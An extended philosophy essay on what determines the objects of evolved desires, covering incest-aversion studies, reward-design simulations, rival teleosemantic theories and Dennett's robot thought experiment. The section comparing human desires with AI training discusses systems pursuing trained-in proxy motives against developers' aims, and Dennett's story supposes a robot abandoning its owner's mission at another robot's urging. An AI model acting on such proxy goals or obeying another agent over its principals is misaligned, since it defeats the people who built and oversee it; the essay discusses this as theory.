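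The desire for children could have arisen in other ways. Selection presumably favoured tenderness towards infants, and someone who enjoys looking after other people's babies may come to want one of her own. She may also learn to want children because people around her value family life. In either case the desire would be real and strong, but natural selection would not have favoured it for producing offspring. Oddly, the desire that most resembles a desire for fitness would then have no evolved function of its own. A teleosemantic theory would have to explain its content in another way, perhaps by the person's history of learning or by the concepts that make up the desire.

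Contraception may be changing this, because when sex no longer leads reliably to children, how many children people have depends more on how many they want. If differences in wanting children are partly heritable, selection could now favour the desire for children directly. Philosophers who base a trait's function on recent selection would then have to say that this desire is acquiring a function it may have lacked before.

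Wanting a child is different from wanting to pass on genes. A couple who adopt a baby may get exactly what they wanted, even though the baby carries none of their genes and raising it may leave them with fewer resources for biological children.

### Siblings who are not kin

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, so selection should favour an aversion to sex with siblings. But people cannot see who shares their genes. In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that people become averse to sex with those they lived closely with in early childhood. In ancestral conditions, most of these companions would have been siblings. If he was right, unrelated children who grow up together should develop the same aversion.

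The Israeli kibbutzim seemed to offer a test of Westermarck's hypothesis. Until the early 1980s, most of these communal settlements raised children of the same age together in one house, where they ate, studied, bathed and slept. Shor (2015) reports in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples who had grown up this way, from 211 kibbutzim, and found only 14 from the same peer group. The abstract of Shepher's 1971 article, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports none. Shepher took the result as strong support for Westermarck.

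Even 14 couples is only half of one per cent, but a low number means little unless we know how many to expect. Peer groups were small, and their members met many other people, for example in the army. John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that the rate of marriage within peer groups was close to what chance would predict given the other partners available. Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction, since people do not marry everyone they are attracted to.

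Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, therefore interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system about their feelings toward their peers. More than half recalled strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion, though few acted on the attraction. Shor and Simchai think that people held back largely because an affair could damage a close-knit group. However, they did not compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders, so growing up together might still have weakened attraction between peers. In a later survey of 49 participants by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, the longer men had lived with a female peer, the less attractive they found the idea of sex with her, while women found the idea more attractive the longer they had lived with a male peer.

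Evidence from Taiwan is stronger, though indirect. Arthur Wolf studied over 14,000 arranged marriages there. In some, the couple first met on their wedding day. In others, the husband's family had adopted the wife as a girl and raised her with him. The couples who met as adults had 25 per cent more children, and those who had grown up together divorced about two and a half times as often. Wolf attributes this to sexual aversion, especially since marriages did worst when the girl had joined the family youngest. Critics reply that families may have treated adopted girls badly, or that such marriages carried less prestige. Couples raised together also still had quite a number of children, so any aversion was often too weak to prevent sex.

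Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) ran a more direct test in *The architecture of human kin detection*. They propose that the mind unconsciously estimates how closely related each familiar person is, and they call this estimate a kinship index. A high index for someone makes a person more willing to help her and more averse to sex with her. They predicted that the index would depend on two cues. An older child can see his mother caring for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child was not there when his older siblings were born, so he has to rely on how long he has lived with them.

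In the studies, more than 600 people answered questions about their families, how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was. Among people who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling when he or she was a baby, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped more, felt more disgust and disapproved of incest more strongly. The result for help came from 185 cases, and the result for moral disapproval came from only 47. Among people who had seen their mother caring for the sibling, the number of years made no difference.

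Only older siblings can have both cues, seeing their mother with the baby and living with the sibling. Among 128 pairs of an older and a younger sibling, having seen the mother with the baby correlated with help at 0.32, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers controlled for time spent living together. Time living together correlated with help at 0.24, which fell to 0.04 after they controlled for the other cue. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection*, a summary by the same researchers, younger siblings needed 14 to 16 years of living together to reach the levels of help and aversion produced by seeing the mother with the baby.

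Lieberman and colleagues report that years of living together predicted help and sexual aversion even towards step-siblings and adopted siblings, whom participants knew to be unrelated. This finding bears directly on the felt object. The article reports it in one sentence and puts the figures in a supplement, but it deserves more attention because it helps separate living together from being related. The two coincide in most families, and their correlation in this sample was about 0.70.

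The evidence is also correlational, as the authors acknowledge. Stable or religious families might produce both long co-residence and strict morals. The authors argue against this explanation by pointing out that moral disapproval tracked years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports almost the opposite, with time spent living with a same-sex sibling influencing disgust and moral judgement, while time with an opposite-sex sibling showed no such pattern. Both results come from little data, so the argument from siblings' sex is not secure.

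Suppose that the main finding holds and that a woman feels disgust at the thought of sex with her adopted brother. She knows that they are not related, so she knows that a desire to avoid inbreeding would be satisfied whether or not they had sex. Yet she is still averse to sex with him. The natural conclusion is that she wants to avoid sex with this man, and that avoiding inbreeding only explains why people have such aversions.

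A teleosemanticist could resist this conclusion. If the kinship index is a kind of representation, it misrepresents the adopted brother as kin, and the aversion is a response to that error. People can also go on wanting something they already have if they don't know they have it, like the man who didn't know his sick friend had recovered. But this woman knows her brother is not kin, and only the mechanism has failed to respond to that fact. The teleosemanticist therefore has to infer what she wants from the state of the mechanism and set aside what she knows.

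### Why selection favours proxies

Sex and a shared childhood home are proxies. Neither is fitness itself, but responding to them in the right way raised ancestors' fitness. One obvious reason selection produced creatures that respond to proxies instead of pursuing fitness is that fitness is too hard to detect, since it depends on events such as the births of grandchildren. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows a further reason, which would apply even if fitness were easy to detect.

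Their model uses reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. A reward function r assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. The agent learns from these numbers as it lives in an environment drawn at random from some range of environments, and the result is a life history h. A separate fitness function F gives each life history a score. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest expected score:

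r* = argmax E[F(h)]

The maximum is over all available reward functions, and the expectation is over the environments and the life histories that result when the agent learns with r in them. The agent never learns from F. Reward affects fitness only through the agent's behavior.

The agents in the simulations learn by a standard method called Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

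new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + 0.99 × the highest Q available in the next state]

The learning rate α determines how much each new experience changes the estimate, and the factor 0.99 makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random, so it can discover something better. A reward's effect on the estimates spreads backwards one step at a time, from the state where the reward occurs to the states that lead there.

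In the hungry–thirsty simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with barriers that force detours. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions vary between environments. Eating stops the agent being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep going back and forth between food and water.

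Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most, because the agent is nearly always hungry. Fitness is the same in both, but the best reward function penalises thirst by 0.04. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because when being free of thirst was too rewarding, agents drank enough but did not eat often enough.

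Rewarding something that does not itself add to fitness can help an agent learn within its lifetime. An agent rewarded only for eating gets nothing when it drinks. It has to walk to the food and eat first, and it may need many such trips before it learns that drinking is worthwhile. With a penalty for thirst, drinking brings an immediate benefit. Given unlimited time, Q-learning would also find the best behaviour using a reward based on fitness, so the advantage of the thirst penalty comes from the limits on the agent's life and learning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations.

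The gap is wider in the boxes simulation. The grid now has two boxes, and a closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a life of 20,000, so nothing the agent does in the first half can add to its fitness.

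The search covered about 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was rewarding even when it was empty. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew to open boxes, and their fitness rose at a nearly constant rate. Agents whose reward depended only on fitness had to learn only then that boxes were worth opening. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play and curiosity in animals.

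In both simulations, the agent could detect the events that raised its fitness, and one of the available reward functions matched fitness exactly, but a different one led to higher fitness. The agents are far simpler than people, and a reward signal is not the same as a desire. The researchers also searched through a fixed set of reward functions instead of letting a population evolve. But the simulations show that a creature with a short life and limited ability to learn can achieve higher fitness by responding to proxies than to fitness itself.

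They also suggest why proxies fail. A reward function is optimal only for a particular range of environments. If thirst no longer prevented agents from eating, an agent penalized for thirst would still go back and forth to the water, although it could gain more fitness by staying with the food. Contraception similarly removes a link between sex and children that held while selection shaped sexual desire.

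The model does not settle what the thirst signal is about. The signal could be read as being about not being thirsty, being able to eat, or fitness, because in these environments avoiding thirst lets agents eat, and being able to eat increases their fitness. But the penalty for thirst succeeded because it kept agents able to eat, and the reward for opening boxes succeeded because it taught them how to get food. Each served fitness through a particular benefit, as the weaker version of the argument from function requires.

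### The comparison with AI training

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the gap between fitness and human desires as a warning about artificial intelligence. They point out that natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, reproductive success, but humans came to care about things like sweetness and sex, and later invented sweeteners and contraception. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this too favours whatever motives happen to produce good scores during training, and that a powerful system with new options might pursue those motives in ways its developers never wanted.

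One reply is that evolution has no aim, so people did not defeat one when they began to use contraception. AI developers do have aims, and they can test a system and retrain it if it behaves badly, whereas nobody was checking human desires as they evolved.

The reply is correct about evolution, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require evolution to have an aim. It requires only that shaping a creature by some standard does not ensure that the creature will pursue that standard, and the simulations support this. *Reward Function Design* describes a similar gap within AI training. Some systems choose between plans using a learned estimate of reward instead of the reward itself, and the estimate can become inaccurate in situations unlike those in training. How serious the gap will be in a particular system depends partly on how well its developers can detect and correct it, which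 we cannot learn from the history of human desires.

Because selection has no aim, it is harder to say how far humans have departed from what it favoured. If the standard is fitness, a couple who use contraception have departed from it completely. If the standard is the benefit that each desire brought, the answer depends on which benefit we choose.

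## Which effect of a desire counts as its object

Most of the rules for choosing among the effects of a desire began as answers to a puzzle about frogs. A frog will snap at almost anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly but can also be a pellet that someone tosses past. Some state of the frog's brain triggers the snap, and Fodor challenged teleosemantics by asking what this state represents. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small dark thing. The history of selection seems to fit all three answers, because ancestral frogs that snapped at small dark things caught flies and so got food. This is the best-known case of functional indeterminacy.

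In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau first rules out the idea that the frog's state represents any small dark thing. Functions are effects that helped ancestors, and a frog gains nothing by swallowing a speck of dirt. But this reasoning doesn't single out flies. Catching a fly does a frog no good unless the fly reaches its stomach, and a full stomach does it no good unless nutrients reach its blood. Even the nutrients make no difference to selection unless the frog leaves offspring. The state could therefore represent a fly, something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients or an aid to reproduction.

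In his 2016 chapter, Papineau states the general rule behind this reasoning. Suppose a system responds to an internal state R with behaviour B, and the system's purpose is to achieve E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B will lead to E. For the frog, B is the snap. If E is catching an insect, C is the presence of an insect within reach. If E is nourishment, C is the presence of something the frog can digest. If E is offspring, C would have to include whatever else the frog needs to breed. We therefore cannot tell what the frog's state represents until we know what the snap is for. Papineau concludes that states as simple as this one have content only relative to the biological system in which we place them.

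In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two sources of the difficulty. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns different events on the causal path that leads to the state. For example, a passing mosquito causes a pattern of light on a dragonfly's retina, and selection might have favoured the dragonfly's response for its connection with the mosquito or with the pattern. Vertical indeterminacy concerns different properties of the same thing. Mosquitoes are small, nutritious and free of poison, and all of these properties helped the dragonflies that caught them.

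### The sweetener test

For a desire, the causal path runs forward to its effects. In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury uses Papineau's example of the desire to eat something sweet. Its functions are to get a person to eat something sweet, and thereby to get sugar into her body, raise her metabolic activity, and help her pass on her genes.

A version of the vertical problem arises within this chain. An ancestor who ate a ripe fig ate something both sweet and sugary. Even if we knew that the desire was for eating and not for anything later, we might not know whether it was for eating something sweet or something sugary.

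An example with a calorie-free sweetener shows how these candidates differ. Suppose a woman craves something sweet and eats a jelly made with such a sweetener, which gives her almost no energy. The jelly is as sweet as she hoped, and her craving goes away. The end of the craving doesn't show that she got what she craved, because a pill might have ended it too. She got what she craved if the object of her craving was to eat something sweet, but not if it was sugar, energy or more copies of her genes.

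### Desires first, then beliefs

On Papineau's theory, a belief such as the belief that grass is green does not have the function of producing any particular result, because it serves whatever desires the believer has. A desire does have such a function, so Papineau starts with desires and derives the truth conditions of beliefs from what would satisfy the desires they serve.

He gives the example of a forgetful person who goes to the fridge for ice-cream. An out-of-date memory of what was in the fridge caused the person's belief, but the belief is still that there is ice-cream in the fridge now, because that is what would make the trip succeed.

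We can't avoid biology by defining a desire's satisfaction condition as whatever results from acting on true beliefs, because truth has itself been defined in terms of satisfaction. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* compares the attempt to solving a single equation with two unknowns. Suppose the woman with the craving goes to the fridge for the jelly. She might want something sweet and believe that the fridge contains something sweet, or she might want sugar and believe that it contains sugar. Acting on a true belief would satisfy her desire in either case, so this requirement cannot decide between the two interpretations.

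Papineau uses biological function to determine what the desire is for, then derives the content of the belief from the desire, so an error about the desire would produce an error about the belief. If the woman's craving is really for sugar, the belief that led her to the fridge is a false belief about sugar, even if she has read the label on the packet.

This approach requires each desire to have a single function, or at least one that stands out. Papineau says that a desire for warmth aims at being warm, and that being warm satisfies it whether or not reproductive success follows. He then asks whether his theory allows him to say this. If the desire for sex has the function of producing sex, it also has the function of producing conception and offspring, because sex was selectively advantageous only when it led to them. He says a desire has a "concertina" of functions, although it has only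 one satisfaction condition. Taken alone, his rule selects every link in the craving chain, so it does not settle the jelly case.

### The effect specific to a part

To choose among these functions, Papineau borrows an idea that Neander published in 1995. Many parts of the body have smaller parts. The cardiovascular system, for example, includes the heart, lungs and blood vessels. The heart has the functions of pumping blood, thereby circulating oxygen, and thereby helping the animal survive and reproduce. If oxygen fails to circulate, the heart may still be working perfectly, because the fault may lie in the lungs. But a heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning, so pumping is the function specific to the heart.

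Papineau defines a part's specific function as the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where we treat the part as a single unit. He takes a desire's satisfaction condition to be its specific function. For example, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has performed that function even if the stomach is malfunctioning and the water does nothing for survival.

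The same reasoning rules out the later effects of the craving as its object. If a woman eats a fig and her gut fails to absorb the sugar, the fault is in her gut. If her cells cannot use the sugar in her blood, the fault is in her metabolism. If she has plenty of energy but no children, her craving need not be at fault. The only effect left is eating something sweet, so the rule implies that the jelly satisfied her craving.

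The same reasoning seems to rule out eating too. Suppose she looks for cake in the cupboard and finds none. She eats nothing, but the mistake is in her belief that there was cake there, and nothing is wrong with her craving. An unsatisfied desire is not usually defective. So by the standard that ruled out sugar and energy, eating is not specific to the craving either. Only an earlier effect would be, such as making her try to get food. But a person who craves cake does not get what she craves as soon as she starts looking for it.

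One way to repair the rule is to compare the occasions on which a desire succeeds. When the woman craves something sweet, she may go to the fridge one day and to a bakery the next, depending on what she believes. She opens the fridge on only some of these occasions, while trying to get something is common to all desires. Eating something sweet is the earliest effect that the successful occasions share and that distinguishes this desire from others.

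This version also allows some desires to aim further along the chain. For example, a diabetic whose blood sugar has fallen too low may want to raise it. She can eat sweets or inject the hormone glucagon, and the earliest result they share is higher blood sugar. A sugar-free jelly would therefore leave her desire unsatisfied, which is clearly right.

The repaired rule still has a gap, because it may not settle whether a craving is for sweetness or for sugar. Most sweet things that human ancestors ate contained sugar, so when their cravings succeeded, they usually ate something both sweet and sugary. Papineau lists eating something sweet and taking in sugar as separate functions. If they are separate links in the chain, the rule selects the earlier one, eating something sweet, and the jelly satisfies the craving. But if they are two descriptions of one act, the rule gives no reason to choose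 sweetness over sugar.

### The systems that use a desire

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines function more broadly than Neander does. In her account, a thing can have a proper function because of its own history of selection, as the heart does. It can also have a derived proper function, which comes from the device that made it, if that device has a function it normally performs by making things of this kind.

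To derive a representation's content from its function, Millikan looks at the system that uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a beaver that splashes its tail to warn of danger. The consumers are the nearby beavers, which dive for cover. The consumer of the frog's visual state is its prey-catching system. That system fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan takes the state to represent frog food.

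The consumers of a desire would be the systems that plan and carry out actions. The desire's content is a result that these systems bring about, not a condition they rely on. According to Kingsbury, Millikan holds that a desire's function is to help cause its own fulfilment, and that its content is the state of affairs that results when it performs this function. A desire to eat differs from a desire to drink because, when it works properly, it helps cause eating. This is not circular, because a history of selection can give a state the function of leading to eating before we say anything about what the state represents.

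Millikan also uses past successes in what she calls a "Normal explanation", which describes how things of a certain type have historically performed their function. She relies on the version with the least possible detail. For the heart, this version includes the heart's structure, the blood vessels connected to it and the electrical impulses that stimulate it, but not the source of those impulses.

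Kingsbury applies this to a person who wants coffee and believes there is coffee in her mug. A synthetic drink with caffeine and exactly the same taste might relieve her desire. But the Normal explanation of how her belief performs its function refers to coffee, not a substitute.

Similarly, the jelly may relieve the woman's craving without satisfying it. This would be so if the craving is an inherited response to sweetness, because the explanation of how it helped her ancestors would have to mention sugar. But Millikan also claims that conscious purposes have functions that match their conscious contents. If the woman consciously wants to eat something sweet, that desire has the function of getting her to do so, and the jelly satisfies it. On Millikan's theory, the jelly can therefore satisfy the conscious desire but not the inherited craving that goes with it, even if the woman cannot tell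 them apart.

The Encyclopedia describes a case, invented by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, that shows a problem with tying content to benefit. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

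Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see red things. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. On Millikan's theory, however, the state represents a place free of snorf, and she accepts this result. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red flowers. But people climb hills to watch the sunrise, and a desire to avoid snorf cannot explain why the kimu would walk towards the flag. Their behaviour suggests that they want to see red. Like the jelly, the flag provides what the creature responds to but not the benefit.

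### Desires that no ancestor had

None of our ancestors craved sugar-free jelly, so it is not obvious how a desire for it could have a function. Millikan answers with the idea of derived functions, which Kingsbury explains using a chameleon. When the chameleon is on a surface with green and brown blotches, the mechanism that matches its skin to its background has the function of producing green and brown blotches. The resulting pattern has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, even if no chameleon has ever had exactly that pattern.

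Similarly, a new desire can get its function from the mechanism that formed it. Millikan makes a related point in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, where she says that one function of her digestive system is to digest chocolate mousse, although selection never favoured the system for digesting mousse in particular.

The mechanism must still have a history. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person, formed by accident from scattered molecules. The double's heart would have no proper function, because neither selection nor a product of selection made it. Millikan compares it to fool's gold, which can look like gold without being gold. On a theory that bases content on proper functions, the double's cravings would have no objects, however strongly it felt them.

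Kingsbury points out that derived functions are only part of the answer. The chameleon's skin has to match the surface, but it is less clear what state of affairs a new desire has to bring about. Millikan's solution is to map mental states systematically onto states of affairs and explain how the parts of a thought contribute to its content. A new desire, such as the wish to dance around a magnolia tree, can then get its content from familiar parts.

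This affects the sweetener test. Someone on a diet may go to a shop to find something sweet without sugar. If every desire for something sweet were a desire for sugar, she would want what she was trying to avoid. Millikan can use derived functions to say that the dieter wants a sugar-free jelly, while leaving open whether an older craving behind this desire is for sugar.

### The property that explains the others

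Artiga thinks that Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem but not the vertical one. The theory can exclude a pattern of light on a dragonfly's retina, because the pattern does not help explain how the dragonfly's motor system catches prey. But the system succeeded partly because the prey was small, nutritious and free of poison, and a Normal explanation may have to mention all three properties.

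His own proposal adds a step. We collect the properties that the Normal explanation must mention and that tend to occur together. The state represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur with it.

Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire when a small target moves across its view, and steer the dragonfly towards the target so accurately that it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The target is then small, nutritious and able to fly because it is a mosquito, whereas its size and its nutritional value do not explain each other. The neurons therefore represent a mosquito.

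One way to compare the candidates is to list every pair of properties in which one helps explain the other, and count how often each property helps explain another. Real dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects as well as mosquitoes, so Artiga accepts that the content is something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", or roughly "bug".

Artiga offers this rule as a sufficient condition for content and says that beliefs and desires might require amendments. For a desire, the candidates would have to be effects of the state instead of conditions in the world that make a response succeed. We could use the links of the craving chain, which are eating, sugar intake, energy, survival with offspring and more copies of the genes. Each link helps to explain all the later ones, so eating explains four, sugar intake three, energy two, survival one and the extra copies none. In a chain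 of causes, this way of counting always favours the earliest link. If we added the decision to eat at the start, it would explain five links and score highest.

The rule is more useful for choosing between properties of the food. Ripe fruit was sweet, contained sugar and provided energy. The sugar explains both the sweetness and the energy, but the sweetness does not explain the energy. The rule therefore implies that the craving is for sugar and that the jelly does not satisfy it. Being a fig also explains the sugar, so one could object that the craving is for figs, or for a list of foods such as figs and honey. The jelly would not satisfy that craving either.

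This verdict is definite, but the reasons for accepting the rule are weaker for desires than for perception. Artiga wants a theory of content to avoid large and systematic conflicts with common sense and science. His rule meets this standard when it implies that foraging honeybees represent water, because that is how biologists describe them. It also seems right that a toad that snaps at a piece of cardboard has mistaken it for a fly. But the woman who eats the jelly may know what is in it, and most people would say that she got the sweet thing she wanted. If the rule implied that everyone who craves something sweet and chooses a diet drink fails to get what they want, it would have the kind of systematic conflict with common sense that Artiga wants to avoid.

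The rules lead to different verdicts on the jelly:

| Rule | Link selected | Does the jelly satisfy the craving? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papineau's basic rule: the effect the desire has the function of producing | Every link from eating to gene copies | No single verdict | Does not choose between the links |
| Neander's rule, as Papineau applies it: the most immediate effect specific to the desire | Eating something sweet | Yes, if eating something sweet and taking in sugar are separate links | Needs a repair to avoid selecting something earlier than eating |
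| Millikan's rule: the result the desire produces when it performs its proper function in the Normal way | Sugar intake for an inherited craving; eating something sweet for a conscious desire to do so | No for the inherited craving, yes for the conscious desire | Can assign different objects to states that feel the same |
| Artiga's rule, extended to desire: the property that best explains the others | Sugar intake, if we compare the properties of the food | No | Conflicts with what people ordinarily say they want |

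### Whether there is a fact to find

Perhaps no verdict on the jelly is correct, because there is no fact about which link the craving is for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has defended a view of this kind about mental states and biological purposes. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards a creature when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to Millikan, Dennett thinks that we also rely on this stance when we interpret the products of natural selection, and that we always have some freedom in how we interpret them.

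In a passage that Millikan quotes, Dennett says that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, there is "no fact of the matter" about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. Elsewhere he compares borderline cases in psychology to the question whether two kinds of gull belong to different species, which biologists shrug off. The woman with the craving is not confused in these ways, so applying Dennett's view to her would extend it. The argument for doing so would be that her ancestors would have eaten the same figs whether they craved sweet food or sugar. If both interpretations fit everything they did, perhaps nothing makes one of them correct.

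Millikan thinks that Dennett's view owes something to W. V. Quine, who argued that translation is always indeterminate. Quine's argument relies on the theory that a thought's meaning depends on its connections with many other thoughts. An interpreter can then reinterpret one thought if she makes matching changes elsewhere, as we did when we took both the woman's desire and her belief about the fridge to be about sugar. This indeterminacy is holistic because it can affect the whole system of thoughts at once.

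Millikan replies that natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so there is no system of thoughts to reinterpret. What selection favoured depends on what happened in the past, and she argues that there is a definite fact about what happened even if we cannot find it out.

Millikan accepts that selection can leave some matters unsettled. A peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. It can also be unclear how abstractly a causal explanation should describe a cause. Millikan is confident that the frog's state does not represent a dark speck, because being a dark speck does not help explain how a snap benefits the frog. But she doubts that there is any principled way to choose between a fly, nutrition for a frog and particular protein molecules. She calls this indeterminacy local because it does not affect what other signs mean, such as a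 beaver's splash.

Millikan's reply is convincing about whether indeterminacy spreads. Being unsure whether a craving is for sweetness or sugar gives us no reason to doubt that a fear of heights is for avoiding falls. However, her concession about the frog also applies to the craving. Sweet food and sugar are related much as flies and nutrition are, and both help to explain how the craving benefited ancestors. The sweetener test depends on the difference between them, so the indeterminacy is a problem for the test even if it is local. If selection history alone determines the object of an inherited craving, there may be no fact about whether the jelly satisfies it.

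The dieter's desire is more definite. She wants a sugar-free jelly and would put back an equally sweet one that contained sugar. This preference must come from what she has learned during her own life and how she thinks about what she wants, since nothing her ancestors ate can explain it.

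## The purposes of genes and the purposes of persons

The dieter who puts back the sugary jelly is resisting a craving that her genes helped to build. Genes do not want anything, but Dennett uses their role in our evolution to argue that human thought gets its meaning from another source. If he is right, it may seem that people's desires are really for whatever spreads their genes, and that people are mistaken about what they want.

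### The sleeper and the robot

Dennett argues against the common view, held by John Searle and others, that human thoughts have original intentionality, while even very clever machines have only the meaning that people give them. "Intentionality" means being about something. The words in an encyclopedia are about cities and kings only because people write and read them that way, so their intentionality is derived. On Searle's view, a thought about Paris is about Paris whether or not anybody uses or interprets it that way.

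Dennett replies with a story about a woman who wants to experience life in the 25th century. A hibernation capsule can keep her asleep until 2401, but something has to protect and power it for more than four hundred years, and she can't count on her descendants to do it. She could put the capsule in a fixed installation with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might later build a motorway there. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around. Dennett notes that the two designs correspond roughly to plants and animals.

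The woman will be unconscious, so the robot must find energy, recognise danger and make new plans when circumstances change, all without her help. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and hers may have to compete with them for fuel or form alliances with them. It therefore needs to work out intermediate goals from its situation and its main goal, which is to keep her alive. It also needs to monitor its own states, and could probably talk about them well enough to pass for a person. A robot this independent may take up projects that last a century, some of which may be bad for the woman. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission and sacrifice itself for a different cause.

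Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say the same of this robot, however sophisticated it is. Dennett then argues that we are in the robot's position. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. An animal with a brain can react quickly and learn about its surroundings, which genes can't do, and its genes spread if it survives and breeds. If the robot's states have meaning only because of the job the sleeper built it to do, Dennett reasons, then ours have meaning only because of what natural selection favoured in our ancestors. In a passage quoted in Nanay's *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (2006), Dennett says that our genes are "the Unmeant Meaners, and not us".

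Dennett accepts that genes, unlike the sleeper who planned her robot, cannot plan anything. He says that genes only benefit from the design, and that the designer is natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. He thinks the comparison still holds because selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another.

### Where meaning comes from and what it is about

Dennett's argument supports the claim that natural selection explains why our mental states have content at all. This is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that their content is the survival of our genes. Only the stronger claim would mean that people are wrong about what they want.

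One of Dennett's comparisons shows why the stronger claim does not follow. He writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. The marks on a paper list have meaning only because a shopper uses them to remember what to buy. But the list is about milk and eggs, not about the shopper or her reason for writing it, such as feeding her family. Similarly, when the robot detects a flood and moves to higher ground, its state is about the flood, even though it has such states only because the sleeper wanted to survive.

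Dennett does not claim that all our desires are for the survival of our genes, which would leave us no other interests to pursue. He says that our interests, as we conceive them, may diverge from those of our genes, and that we can learn to ignore the original reason for our existence and choose our own highest good. He likewise assumes that the robot in his story can have interests other than the sleeper's survival. When it sacrifices itself for another robot's cause, its project may succeed although the sleeper dies. Dawkins also says, at the end of his book, that people can rebel against their genes, which they could hardly do without aims of their own.

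Pinker has said that the mind's ultimate goal is to copy genes. But in an article for Discover, he calls the theory that people strive to spread their genes obviously wrong, since people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. The same distinction reconciles the two remarks if the first is about why human minds evolved and the second is about what people try to do.

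The robot is a misleading model of a person in one respect. The sleeper gave it her survival as a main goal and the ability to work out other goals from that one, so it is more like Papineau's super-rational creatures, which calculate how to pass on their genes, than like people, who have many separate desires. A closer model would be a robot with separate drives to seek sunlight, avoid floods and stay on good terms with other robots. These drives could get its passenger safely to 2401 even if the robot had no information about her.

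### Whether selection can do a designer's work

Nanay thinks Dennett's comparison fails even on the weaker reading. A programmer's design explains why a computer's states have meaning, and Dennett needs natural selection to explain why ours do. Nanay has two objections.

His first objection is that selection may not explain why organisms have the traits they have. Sober holds that selection only eliminates organisms and creates nothing. Suppose an animal has a daughter with a useful new trait, due to a random mutation, and a son without it. The son dies young. The daughter survives and has a daughter who also has the trait. According to Sober, the granddaughter has the trait because it arose by mutation in her mother and she inherited it, not because her uncle died.

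Neander accepts this for a single round of selection but not for cumulative selection, in which changes build up over generations. A complex organ such as an eye requires many mutations. If selection has made the early ones common, a later one is much more likely to occur in an animal that already has them. Past eliminations may therefore help explain why an animal alive today has eyes. Nanay has argued elsewhere that cumulative selection can explain an individual's traits when resources are limited, but here he leaves the dispute open and concludes only that Dennett relies on a very controversial claim.

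This objection does little to weaken Dennett's position. Sober also argues that selection explains how common a trait is in a population, not why a particular individual has it. Nanay replies on Dennett's behalf that selection need only explain why the human population contains minds with intentionality. A similar reply seems to work for the animal family. The uncle's death may not explain why his niece has the trait, but many such deaths can explain why nearly every member of the species has it many generations later. The etiological account of function requires only this, since it too is about types of trait.

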